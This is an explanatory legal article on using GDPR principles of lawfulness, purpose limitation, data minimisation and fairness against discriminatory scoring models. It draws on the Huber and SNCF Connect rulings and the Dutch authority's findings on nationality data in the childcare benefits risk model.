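# Data protection principles as a tool against discriminatory AI: purpose limitation, minimisation and lawful processing

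## What data protection law requires, and how it differs from discrimination law

Data protection law governs what information about people organisations may collect and use, for what reasons, how long they may keep it, and what they owe the people concerned. Its main instrument in Europe is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018. Discrimination law concerns whether an organisation treats people worse because of characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin. The two bodies of law developed separately, and different authorities usually enforce them. Yet regulators, courts and campaigners have used data protection law against scoring systems and AI models that treat groups unfairly, in disputes over welfare fraud, credit, job placement and platform work.

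Data protection law and discrimination law overlap in profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as the risk of fraud or the ability to repay a loan. A model trained on records of past decisions can reproduce the inequality in those records. *Discriminatory AI and the Law* (Antje von Ungern-Sternberg, 2022) questions the hope that algorithms free of human prejudice would prevent discriminatory decisions. Because profiling by definition uses personal data, most such systems come under the GDPR whether or not anyone suspects them of discriminating.

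### Who must comply, and for which data

The main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Banks, employers, welfare agencies and app companies are controllers. The GDPR also applies to a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The person the data are about is called the data subject, and is protected regardless of nationality or place of residence. The regulation does not cover national security or purely household activities. A separate directive covers the work of police and prosecutors instead.

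A firm that only sells scoring software, and handles no personal data in doing so, is not a controller. Recital 78, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles, only recommends encouraging such producers to take data protection into account. A bank that buys a badly built model is therefore responsible for using it, while the seller is responsible for its own use of personal data, such as in training the model.

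Personal data means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This includes names, location data and online identifiers, as well as a bank's score for a customer or an advertiser's guess about a user. It also includes data that someone could link back to a person using additional information, but not anonymous data. A statistic such as "42% of applicants from this group got a loan" is not personal data because it identifies no one, although unequal treatment of groups often shows up only in such statistics.

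The EU is renegotiating parts of the regulation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position on a package to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules. That position would keep the current definition of personal data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), and add wording to clarify pseudonymisation, the practice of separating data from the details that identify a person. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's talks on its own position had paused after a split inside the EPP, the largest political group.

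### The principles of Article 5

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles underlying the rest of the regulation, several of which are straightforward. Transparency requires controllers to be open with people about what they do with their data. Accuracy requires them to correct or erase wrong data without delay. Storage limitation means keeping data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose needs, and integrity and confidentiality means protecting data against loss, damage and unauthorised use. Accountability makes controllers responsible for following all the principles and for being able to demonstrate that they do. An organisation that has kept no record of its reasoning will therefore have difficulty showing that it complies, even if nobody has proved a fault in its system.

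Lawfulness means that the controller needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6:

- the data subject has consented to the use for one or more specific purposes;
- the controller needs the data for a contract with the data subject, or for steps that person requested before a contract;
- a legal obligation makes the processing necessary;
- the vital interests of the data subject or another person depend on it;
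- the controller needs the data for a task in the public interest or under official authority;
- the controller or a third party has a legitimate interest, and the data subject's interests or fundamental rights do not override it.

Five of the six legal bases require the processing to be necessary. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their own tasks, so a welfare agency will usually rely on the public task basis. This requires an EU or national law that serves a public interest and is proportionate to its aim. Without such a law, the agency will struggle to justify its fraud model legally, however well the model predicts fraud. Private companies often rely on legitimate interests, which requires them to weigh their interests against the rights of the people concerned. Those rights include freedom from discrimination, so unequal effects could in principle be part of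 the assessment.

Fairness is the least specific of the principles. Article 5 requires controllers to process data "fairly", but no article defines the word. Lawyers dispute whether the requirement forbids discrimination, and the dispute became acute over nationality data in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

Purpose limitation has two parts. A controller must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and it must not go on to use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Reuse for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics counts as compatible if the controller applies the required safeguards. For other reuse, Article 6(4) provides a test. Suppose a bank has collected payment records in order to run current accounts and now wants to train a lending model on them. If the customers consent, or if a law permits the reuse as a necessary and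 proportionate means to certain public objectives, the bank does not need the test. Otherwise it must consider at least these factors:

- the link between the purposes (running accounts and granting loans are both banking, though not the same service);
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between bank and customer (someone paying rent from an account may not expect the payment to feed a credit model);
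- the nature of the data, above all whether they are sensitive (payments to a church or a clinic can reveal religion or health);
- the possible consequences for the customers (here, refusal of a loan);
- the safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The article does not specify how much weight each factor carries, so any real case is open to argument. If the bank goes ahead, it must first tell its customers about the new purpose.

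Data minimisation requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. This usually favours holding less data, though a controller that bases decisions on too little may fail the "adequate" requirement. The result depends heavily on how the controller has defined its purpose. If the purpose is to estimate repayment, income is clearly relevant and shoe size is not. Postcode is harder to judge because it may improve the prediction but also act as a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about a protected characteristic, here ethnic origin. Because minimisation tests data only against the purpose, a variable can pass even if most of the harm it causes falls on one group.

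### Sensitive data and automated decisions

Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for special category data. It forbids processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. There are ten exceptions, including explicit consent and a law serving a substantial public interest. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so a controller may process them under the ordinary rules.

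Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are allowed where they are necessary for a contract with the person, where a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or where the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These decisions may use special category data only with explicit consent or under a law based on substantial public interest, again with safeguards. In cases about credit scores, courts have since had to decide how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 and who counts as having made it.

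### Rights, impact assessments and regulators

Data subjects can enforce some of this themselves. Controllers must tell them the purposes and lawful basis of the processing and who receives the data and, at least where Article 22 applies, must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". On request, a person can get a copy of their own data, have errors corrected, and have data erased in certain cases, such as when the controller no longer needs it or processed it unlawfully. A person can also object, on grounds relating to their own situation, to processing that rests on a public task or legitimate interests, and the controller must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds. The controller normally has one month to respond to a request. National or EU law may restrict these rights for aims such as public security or taxation, if the restriction is necessary and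 proportionate. Because the rights belong to individuals, a refused borrower can ask for her own file, but the right of access does not entitle her to the approval rates for people like her.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The controller must describe the processing, assess its necessity, proportionality and risks, and set out measures against those risks. The duty applies in particular to systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with significant effects, and to large-scale use of special category data. Recital 75 lists discrimination among the harms that make processing risky. If the risk would remain high without countermeasures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before starting. Neither Article 35 nor Article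 36, which governs the consultation, obliges the controller to publish the assessment.

Each member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent regulator. It can investigate without waiting for a complaint, order the controller to hand over information, carry out audits, and obtain access to premises and equipment. It can also warn, reprimand, order changes by a deadline, order erasure, and ban the processing temporarily or permanently. Breaches of the principles or of data subjects' rights can lead to fines of up to €20 million or, for companies, 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a missing impact assessment is half that. Each state decides whether and how far its public bodies can be fined, which matters because many of the contested scoring systems belong to governments.

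People can also go to court themselves and claim compensation. They can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and some states let such organisations act without that authorisation.

### Discriminatory effects in Recital 71 and the Charter

None of the GDPR's articles on principles, individual rights or impact assessments contains the word "discrimination". The clearest statement on the subject is in Recital 71. To ensure "fair and transparent processing", a controller that profiles people should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct the causes of inaccuracy and minimise errors. It should also prevent discriminatory effects linked to race or ethnicity, religion or other beliefs, political views, sexual orientation, health, genetic make-up or trade union membership.

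Under the recital's original wording, the controller was to "secure personal data in a manner" that prevents discriminatory effects, which oddly made discrimination sound like a problem of data security. A corrigendum, an official correction of the published text, replaced that passage. Better Regulation, a legal information service, reproduces the wording at issue. In the corrected version, available in *GDPR Recitals*, preventing discriminatory effects is a separate task from security and accuracy. That makes the recital a better argument for reading equality into the GDPR, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles, and a recital cannot create a binding duty by itself.

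The European Union's *Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2016) ranks with the EU treaties, above the GDPR. Article 7 protects private and family life. Article 8 protects personal data and contains the core of the GDPR: fair processing, specified purposes, consent or another basis in law, access, correction and control by an independent authority. Article 21 prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, ethnic or social origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, and the words "such as" leave the list open. A separate paragraph prohibits nationality discrimination within the scope of the treaties. The Charter applies to the EU's institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. A law may limit these rights only if it respects their essence and the limit is necessary and proportionate. Article 1 of the GDPR links it to the Charter by protecting people's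 fundamental rights and freedoms generally, "in particular" their right to data protection.

However, the protected characteristics differ between texts. The last column below covers the two EU equality directives that apply to goods and services, one on race and one on sex.

| Characteristic | Special category under Article 9 | Named in Recital 71 | Named in Charter Article 21 | Covered by the equality directives on goods and services |
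|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disability | As health data | As health status | Yes | No |
| Age | No | No | Yes | No |
| Trade union membership | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nationality | No | No | Yes, within the scope of the treaties | No |

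### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU discrimination law consists mainly of directives, which member states must turn into national law, and its coverage is uneven. *European Union Directives on the Prohibition of Discrimination*, from humanrights.is, explains that the rules on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation apply to employment, while those on race reach beyond it. *Equal treatment between women and men*, the European Parliament's summary of Directive 2004/113, describes a ban on sex discrimination that covers goods and services but not the content of media or advertising. National laws may give more protection.

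The basic concepts of discrimination law are much the same throughout, and the EU's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), known as the Race Equality Directive, sets them out clearly. It covers work, education, social protection, housing, and goods and services available to the public, but excludes differences of treatment based on nationality.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. A bank that deducts points from applicants because they are Roma discriminates directly. The directive contains no general defence for good business reasons, only narrow exceptions such as genuine occupational requirements.

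Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule, criterion or practice would put people of a particular origin at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot objectively justify it. To justify it, the organisation must show that the rule has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary to achieve it. The definition does not require intent. Most disputes over statistical models concern indirect discrimination, since few developers write ethnic origin into a formula.

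Discrimination would be very hard to prove if claimants had to demonstrate everything themselves, so the Race Equality Directive divides the burden of proof. The claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and national rules may allow statistics for this purpose. The organisation must then prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment. The directive does not shift the burden in this way in criminal cases, and states may choose not to shift it where the court itself investigates the facts. The GDPR's accountability principle places a burden on the controller from the start, but that burden is to demonstrate compliance with data protection rules.

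As adopted in 2000, the directive required equality bodies to assist victims, conduct surveys, publish reports and make recommendations. It did not require states to let these bodies demand access to a company's computers or halt a system, as a data protection authority can. Two directives adopted in 2024 set stronger standards for equality bodies.

### One loan model, two sets of questions

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants from group A, an ethnic majority, and 1,000 from group B, a minority. The model contains no data on ethnic origin. It approves 600 applicants from group A and 420 from group B, or 60% and 42%. Dividing 42 by 60 gives a ratio of 0.70: people in group B get loans at 70% of the rate for group A. (The ratio depends on what one counts. Refusal rates are 40% and 58%, a ratio of 1.45, on exactly the same facts. All the numbers here are invented.)

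A court hearing a discrimination claim from a refused applicant in group B would begin with the gap in approval rates. Since the model does not use ethnic origin, indirect discrimination is the likelier claim, unless some input tracks ethnic origin so closely that using it amounts to the same thing. The Race Equality Directive sets no numerical threshold for deciding whether a ratio of 0.70 is a "particular disadvantage". American employment guidelines of 1978 generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, but that figure has no force in EU law. The court would also need to consider sample size. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap of 18 percentage points is about eight times its standard error, the usual measure of random variation, which is too large to attribute seriously to chance. With 50 in each group, and so 30 approvals against 21, the gap is less than twice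 its standard error, and the lender could plausibly attribute it to chance.

If the court presumes discrimination, the lender must justify the model. Avoiding loans that people cannot repay is a legitimate aim, so the argument will mostly be about necessity. Suppose that removing postcode from the model changes approval rates to 59% and 51%, a ratio of 0.86, and raises defaults among borrowers from 4.0% to 4.1%. The lender would then struggle to show that it needs the postcode. If defaults rose to 7% instead, its case would look much stronger.

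A data protection authority could investigate the same lender without calculating the 0.70 figure. It would ask which lawful basis covers the processing, and whether the lender collected the payment records for this purpose or a compatible one. It would also ask whether each input, including postcode, helps estimate repayment, and whether any input reveals ethnic origin or health. The authority would then check whether a person took part in the decision, what the lender told applicants about the model's logic, and whether the lender carried out an impact assessment that considered discrimination. The gap in approvals could come up when the authority reviews that assessment, and Recital 71 would support raising it.

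A lender could answer all these questions well and still approve 60% of one group and 42% of the other, while another could approve 60% of both without a lawful basis for any of its data. When the authority and the court examine the same variable, such as the postcode, the authority asks whether the lender needs it for its purpose, while the court asks whether that need justifies the disadvantage to group B. Calculating the ratio also poses a practical problem, because someone must know or estimate which applicants belong to group B, and data on ethnic origin fall under Article 9.

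### Three ways data protection might help

Data protection law can prevent discrimination most directly by keeping data out of the system. A lender may not use a piece of information if it has no lawful basis for it, collected it for an incompatible purpose, does not need it, or is barred from processing it by the Article 9 prohibition. The model then cannot treat people differently based on that information. Nobody has to prove a disadvantage first, and the rules apply when the lender collects the data and builds the model, before it refuses anyone.

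Data protection law can also expose how a system works. Applicants can learn that a model exists, obtain their own data and receive meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In the impact assessment, the lender must record its purposes, why it considers the processing necessary and the risks it foresees. The authority can demand this document, the data and access to the equipment. A claimant in a discrimination case needs facts from which a court may presume unequal treatment, and this material could provide them.

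Data protection law also lets a regulator open an investigation on its own initiative, order the lender to change the model by a set date, fine the lender, or ban the processing altogether. A ban covers every applicant the model would have scored, including people who never knew it existed.

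## Data on foreigners in Germany and gender titles on French rail tickets

Under data protection law, whether a system may use a piece of information usually depends on whether the controller needs it. Two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, show how this necessity test can protect people from unequal treatment. One concerned a German register of foreigners, the other an online form for buying French train tickets. Neither involved AI, but training a model on personal data and using the model to score someone both count as processing, so the same test applies to a developer who wants to include nationality or gender.

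### The German register of foreigners

Heinz Huber, an Austrian, moved to Germany in 1996 to work as a self-employed insurance agent. Like other foreigners who stayed longer than three months, he had an entry in the Ausländerzentralregister, a central register run by the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees. It held his name, date and place of birth, nationality, sex, marital status, passport details, residence status and a record of his entries into and exits from Germany. For other people, the register could include expulsion proceedings, arrest warrants and suspected drug or terrorism offences. Some public bodies could search it for groups of people who shared a characteristic. Germany had no central register of its own nationals, who appeared only in about 7,700 district registers. Those registers also covered foreign residents but held less information about them than the central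 register did.

In July 2000 Huber asked the authorities to delete his data because the register discriminated against him. They refused. An administrative court in Cologne sided with Huber, the government appealed, and the appeal court referred the matter to the CJEU. In *Heinz Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2008), the Court applied the Data Protection Directive of 1995 because the GDPR did not yet exist. The directive's public task basis had almost the same wording as the GDPR's. In *CJEU, Judgment of 16 December 2008, C-524/06, Huber*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing traces parts of Article 5 GDPR back to the judgment.

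Germany used the register to apply residence law, compile statistics and fight crime. The CJEU largely accepted Germany's case on residence law. EU citizens may live in another member state for more than three months only under certain conditions, such as having a job or enough money, and the authorities need some data to check these conditions, which do not apply to Germans living in Germany. However, the register could contain only the data necessary to apply residence law, the office had to keep them up to date, and only authorities with powers over residence could have access. Keeping the data in one central place also had to make the law's application more effective. The Court left the German judges to decide whether the register met these requirements, but they could not define "necessary" themselves, because the word must have the same meaning in every member state.

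The CJEU held that storing data about identifiable individuals for statistical purposes could not be necessary "on any basis". Member states may count who moves in and out, but they need only anonymous information to do so.

The CJEU could not apply the necessity test to crime-fighting, because the 1995 directive excluded the state's activities in criminal law. It turned instead to the treaty ban on nationality discrimination, which required comparing Germans with other EU citizens living in Germany. Fighting crime means prosecuting offences whoever commits them, so the two groups are in the same situation for this purpose. The court therefore held that systematically processing only the foreigners' data was prohibited discrimination.

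The last two answers differ in what would have fixed the problem. If equality were the only test, Germany could have fixed the crime-fighting problem by registering Germans too, although their right to privacy would have been a serious obstacle. The ruling on crime also protected only EU citizens, so it did not help a Turkish resident. The ruling on statistics did not depend on a comparison with Germans, and its wording covers any individual's data in such a register, so adding 80 million Germans would have made the breach larger.

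The residence ruling was more lenient. Advocate General Poiares Maduro had advised the Court that necessity was a demanding standard. In a passage quoted in *Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland (European Citizenship)*, he wrote that the authority "must demonstrate that the measure is the least restrictive" way to achieve its aim. Yet the Court accepted that centralisation could be necessary if it made applying the law "more effective", even if the district registers already held all the relevant data. A benefits agency could make a similar argument for an extra variable in a fraud model.

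### "Monsieur" or "Madame"

SNCF Connect sells tickets, season tickets and discount cards for French trains online. Its customers had to tick either "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an LGBTI rights association, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The CNIL closed the case in March 2021 because it considered that the company needed the title to perform its contract with the customer, since addressing people by title is customary in business and official correspondence. Mousse challenged that decision before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which referred questions to the CJEU. Mousse could not rely on Article 9 of the GDPR, since gender identity, like sex, is not a special category of data.

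In *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), SNCF Connect* (2025), the CJEU started from the rule that courts must narrowly interpret every lawful basis other than consent. Processing is not necessary if the controller could reasonably achieve its purpose just as effectively by means that intrude less on people's rights.

For the contract basis, processing must be "objectively indispensable", according to the English version of the CJEU's press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025). The company had to be able to show that it could not achieve the main object of the contract, a train journey, without the data. It was not enough that the data were useful or mentioned in the contract. The CJEU accepted that the company must also communicate with passengers, for instance to send a ticket or announce a change, and may want to do so politely, but it could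 be polite without knowing anyone's gender. It already used phrases such as "Bonjour" and "Merci, bon voyage", as Courthouse News reported from the Advocate General's opinion, and a customer who ticked the wrong title seemingly received the same service.

At the hearing, SNCF Connect added another purpose, saying it might need to know a customer's gender for single-gender carriages on night trains and for assistance to disabled passengers. The CJEU replied that the company could ask the customers using those services. Collecting titles from everyone, including people travelling by day without assistance, was disproportionate and breached data minimisation.

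The legitimate interests basis has three conditions, and the CJEU expressed doubts under each:

- The company must pursue a legitimate interest and tell customers what it is when it collects the data. Marketing can qualify, but the Court could not tell from the file whether SNCF Connect had informed anyone.
- The processing must be strictly necessary for that interest. First names and surnames seemed sufficient to personalise a message. The company and the French government argued that courts should take national customs of address into account, but the Court found no room for this in the provision and noted that neutral greetings would respect those customs anyway.
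- The customer's interests and rights must not override the company's. People buying a train ticket do not expect the seller to process their gender identity, and an interest in marketing cannot prevail where there is a risk to their fundamental rights, including a risk of discrimination.

The CNIL had also pointed out that customers could later object to the use of their title. The Court considered this irrelevant, since the right to object presupposes that the processing is lawful.

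The CJEU told the French judges to check the alleged risk of discrimination, in particular under the EU directive on sex discrimination in goods and services. It added that the directive also covers discrimination arising from a change of gender identity, but did not say whether that includes a customer who identifies as neither a man nor a woman.

In its *Association Mousse* (2025) judgment of 31 July, the Conseil d'État annulled the CNIL's decision because the compulsory question about titles went beyond what was strictly necessary. SNCF Connect could have made the title optional and still addressed customers in the usual way. The judges saw no need to examine the other two conditions. They refused to fine the company and sent the complaint back to the CNIL. SNCF Connect had told them that it would stop collecting titles by November 2025, and ILGA-Europe's *French Court orders end to mandatory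 gender titles on train tickets* reported that it had complied. Mousse won without proving that anyone had received worse service, and the ruling did not settle whether discrimination law protects non-binary customers.

### Applying the test to a model

Suppose the same company wanted a model to choose 10,000 customers to be offered a discount card. The company has its customers' ages, past journeys and, from the old form, titles.

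It would first have to name its purpose. "Sending offers to customers who are likely to buy a discount card" is reasonably specific, and direct marketing can be a legitimate interest. (The company would also have to deal separately with the fact that it collected the titles for something else, and unlawfully.)

The next question is whether a less intrusive means would work just as effectively. The company could train one model with the titles and another without them. In an invented example, each model chooses 10,000 customers, and 720 of those chosen by the first buy a card, compared with 710 of those chosen by the second. A neutral greeting works as well as "Madame", but the company sells ten fewer cards with the second model. If "just as effectively" means "with exactly the same accuracy", using the titles to choose customers counts as necessary.

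The company weighs its interest against the customers' rights only after that. It would have to consider whether customers expect their title to be used this way, how much data is involved, and what happens to those who get no offer. If the model sends far fewer discounts to women, that counts against the company. But only the legitimate interests basis explicitly requires this weighing.

### When the purpose is accurate prediction

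The problem in this example arises when a controller defines the purpose as predicting something as accurately as possible, because any variable that correlates with the outcome is then arguably necessary. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the law, notes that the point of machine learning is to find patterns that people did not anticipate. A developer can therefore excuse starting with every available variable on the grounds that nobody can know in advance which ones will matter.

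Regulators can easily challenge a vague purpose. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, note that the EU's former advisory body of data protection authorities rejected phrases such as "improving user experience", and that in 2014 the Dutch authority objected to Google's "the provision of the Google service". But they also show that the wording is easy to fix. A streaming company that writes "provide personalized video recommendations" would very likely pass, which is why they call purpose specification largely "an exercise in skilled legal drafting". A lender could write an even more precise purpose, such as "estimating the probability that an applicant will miss three payments within a year", and still rule out hardly any variables.

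Computer scientists have built this weakness into their definitions. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, translate the legal purpose into training a model for optimal performance. They treat a dataset as a table with a row for each person and a column for each feature, and look for the smallest number of cells to keep such that

error after removal − error with all the data ≤ α

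where α is the loss of quality that the controller will tolerate. On data from a bank's telemarketing campaign, their best method kept only 18.75% of the dataset at a cost of 2% in accuracy, and 6.25% at a cost of 5%. This is bad news for any bank that says it needs everything it has. But the amount of "necessary" data also fell by two thirds when the tolerance rose from 2% to 5%, and the GDPR contains no value for α. If the bank sets it at zero, every cell that improves the prediction at all must stay. *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (2020) proposes a method with the same dependence: it makes features coarser, or drops them, until accuracy reaches a threshold that somebody has to choose.

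The formula also doesn't measure who bears the errors, so a proxy such as postcode is kept if it lowers the average error. Biega and Finck point out that removing data can hurt some groups more than others, because a small loss of accuracy overall may be a large one for a particular group. Data the controller removes may still be recoverable. Ganesh and colleagues could partly reconstruct deleted values from correlated ones, a problem that also matters in experiments on removing sensitive variables from models.

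### Strict necessity and the burden of proof

The best reply is that the Court has never treated "useful" and "necessary" as synonyms. SNCF Connect lost even though knowing a customer's title was of some use to it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, applied the same distinction to AI in *Data minimisation and privacy-preserving techniques in AI systems*, republished by Wired-Gov. It said that if data later turn out to help a prediction, that does not make them necessary or justify having collected them. On this view, the lender has to explain in advance why a variable should bear on repayment, rather than put in everything and keep whatever works.

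A court can also review how the controller defines its purpose. In the rail case, the CJEU itself determined that the contract was for transport and limited the night-train argument to night trains. The purpose must be legitimate too, which includes complying with discrimination law, according to guidance that Biega and Finck cite. This requirement rules out purposes such as singling out foreigners for checks where discrimination law forbids it, but it adds little when the stated purpose is neutral and the disadvantage comes from the variables.

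The burden of proof probably matters more in practice. The controller must demonstrate necessity, so a regulator can demand a comparison of the model with and without a variable, and treat a missing comparison as a failure to comply. The ICO's *Data minimisation*, part of its audit toolkit, calls for a review of relevance at each stage of development and a detailed justification for the data that remain. In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch authority found nationality data unnecessary without having to measure any disparity. For the discount-card model, the company would have to justify using the title with only ten extra sales in 10,000 offers, which is a weak case under a strict reading. A variable that prevented a large share of loan defaults would be much harder to exclude, and the argument would then be about how to weigh the rights involved or about discrimination law.

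How strictly minimisation should be interpreted for AI is still disputed. CIPL (2025), a policy think tank, wants regulators to interpret it in a "contextual and flexible" way that takes account of "AI-specific needs", although its proposed test also asks about less intrusive alternatives. This is hard to reconcile with the narrow interpretation in the rail case, at least where a company relies on a contract or on legitimate interests. But even the strict test has to be applied strictly. The CNIL accepted polite custom as proof of necessity, and it took Mousse more than four years to have that decision annulled.

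## Nationality data in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch data protection authority applied the necessity test more strictly than the CNIL had, and to a model that did use machine learning. It also held that discrimination in itself breaks data protection law, a point not decided in either the German or the French case.

About 583,000 Dutch households received childcare benefit, a state contribution to the cost of formal childcare. The benefits office, Toeslagen, then part of the tax office, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded their benefit back, in some cases tens of thousands of euros. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. The main account of how the office used nationality data is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit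 Persoonsgegevens. It appeared five months after a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a separate welfare fraud system. The investigation covered only nationality and only childcare benefit, so it left out the office's other benefits and most of what the office did to parents once it suspected them.

### The benefits office and its risk model

The benefits office had to pay within eight weeks, so it usually paid an advance, checked later and reclaimed whatever it had overpaid. From 2011 politicians pressed it to fight fraud, and they pressed harder after the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash.

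The office had a legitimate reason to use nationality data when deciding who could receive childcare benefit, but its other uses of the data were a problem. Dutch citizens can receive the benefit, while foreigners can receive it only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, and the conditions for lawful residence depend partly on nationality. An EU citizen has to register with a Dutch municipality, and most people from elsewhere need a residence permit. The authority accepted the use of nationality to check eligibility, even in fully automated decisions, because the office was applying fixed legal criteria to individual facts and parents could object and appeal.

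From 2013 the benefits office used a "risk-classification model" to decide which applications to check. The official aim was to catch mistakes early, before they grew into large debts. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, which produced a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare. Every month the model used the scorecard to give all applications and changes a risk score between 0 and 1, and employees checked the 100 highest by hand. (The office also gave a slightly different account, in which employees checked everything above 0.8 and then the next highest scores.) During a check the office could hold back the payment, and it often asked the parents for documents. The employee could not see which indicators had produced the score.

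One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. Parents had little chance of finding this out, and the regulator also missed it at first. After a tip in April 2017, the regulator asked the tax office about nationality. The tax office replied in July that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The director of the benefits office corrected this only in April 2019, when inspectors visited, questioned staff and examined the systems. One screen showed a person registered as both Dutch and Turkish.

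### Dual nationality kept after 2014

Until 6 January 2014, the Dutch population register recorded any second nationality that a Dutch citizen held, and the benefits office copied this information. The new register that replaced it on that date stopped recording second nationalities, a change the regulator's predecessor had recommended in 2012. The benefits office should have deleted its copies then, but it kept them.

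On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the tax office's system still listed 1.4 million people with dual nationality. Two years later, the office could not reconstruct how many of them had been Dutch applicants for childcare benefit. By 12 January 2020, the number listed had fallen to 110,000, of whom 3,400 had applied for the benefit. The office finished deleting the dual nationality data on 30 June 2020.

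The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, treated the processing of Dutch citizens' second nationalities as a breach of the lawfulness principle. The benefits office relied on its public task as the legal basis. But a Dutch citizen meets the nationality condition for the benefit regardless of any second nationality, so the office did not need to know about it.

The authority did not call this violation discriminatory. Storing someone's second nationality does not in itself treat that person worse than anyone else, so a discrimination claim based on storage alone would have been difficult. But the stored data made worse treatment possible. Staff looking for organised fraud requested both nationality fields, so a search for Ghanaians could include a Dutch citizen who was also Ghanaian.

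### Being foreign as a risk indicator

The risk model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, even if they had a second nationality, and everyone else as non-Dutch. Non-Dutch applicants received a higher risk score, which could trigger a check only in combination with other indicators. The authority could document the practice from March 2016 to October 2018, although the tax office said it had begun in 2013.

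It is unclear how much difference the indicator made. The scorecard for May 2018 gave 8 points to one value of the nationality variable and −1 to the other, but the authority published only that line, and the effect of a nine-point difference is hard to judge without the rest. The model scored hundreds of thousands of households. If employees did check 100 applications a month, it selected about 3,100 in the 31 months that the authority could document.

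The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the indicator unlawful because it was a poor guide to who qualified. A German registered in Utrecht and an American with a valid permit can both meet the residence condition, but the model grouped them with people who had no right to the benefit. The authority suggested a better indicator, based on whether the applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a municipality, or a citizen of another country with a valid permit. Because this less far-reaching alternative existed, using nationality alone was not necessary.

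The alternative is less intrusive because it no longer raises the score of foreigners who qualify. This is an unusual sense of "less intrusive", since the office would need more personal data, adding registration and residence status to nationality. The authority's necessity assessment was therefore already comparing how the model treated different groups.

The authority also judged the indicator against the legal conditions for the benefit, which avoided the mistake of treating accurate prediction as the purpose. The model was supposed to find incorrect applications of every kind, including those with the wrong hours or income. The tax office had added the indicator because of what earlier checks had found, and could have argued that being foreign predicted mistakes, whatever the reason. The office itself did judge the indicator by its predictive value. It dropped the indicator in October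 2018 because retraining showed that nationality no longer improved the model, which it attributed to better public information and a better application form. If nationality had still predicted errors, the office would presumably have kept the indicator.

### From unlawful to unfair

After finding the indicator unnecessary, the authority asked whether using it was also unfair. The Dutch version of the GDPR translates "fairly" as *behoorlijk*, which also means "properly". According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the principle at least forbids processing that conflicts with fundamental principles of law, among them the prohibition of discrimination in the Dutch constitution and in human rights treaties. It then used a test with four conditions, all of which had to be met:

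- the people compared are in sufficiently similar situations;
- the office made a distinction between them;
- the distinction put some of them at a disadvantage;
- there was no reasonable and objective justification, either because the aim was not legitimate or because the distinction was out of proportion to it.

Dutch and foreign applicants were all parents asking for the same benefit, but the model distinguished between them, and foreigners were more likely to be checked manually. The authority regarded this as a disadvantage in itself. It did not calculate how many more foreigners were checked or how many of those checks ended badly. The office had the burden of proving that the distinction was justified, under both human rights case law and the GDPR's accountability principle. It failed because a better indicator was available, which was also why it had failed on necessity. The processing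 was therefore discriminatory, and for that reason improper.

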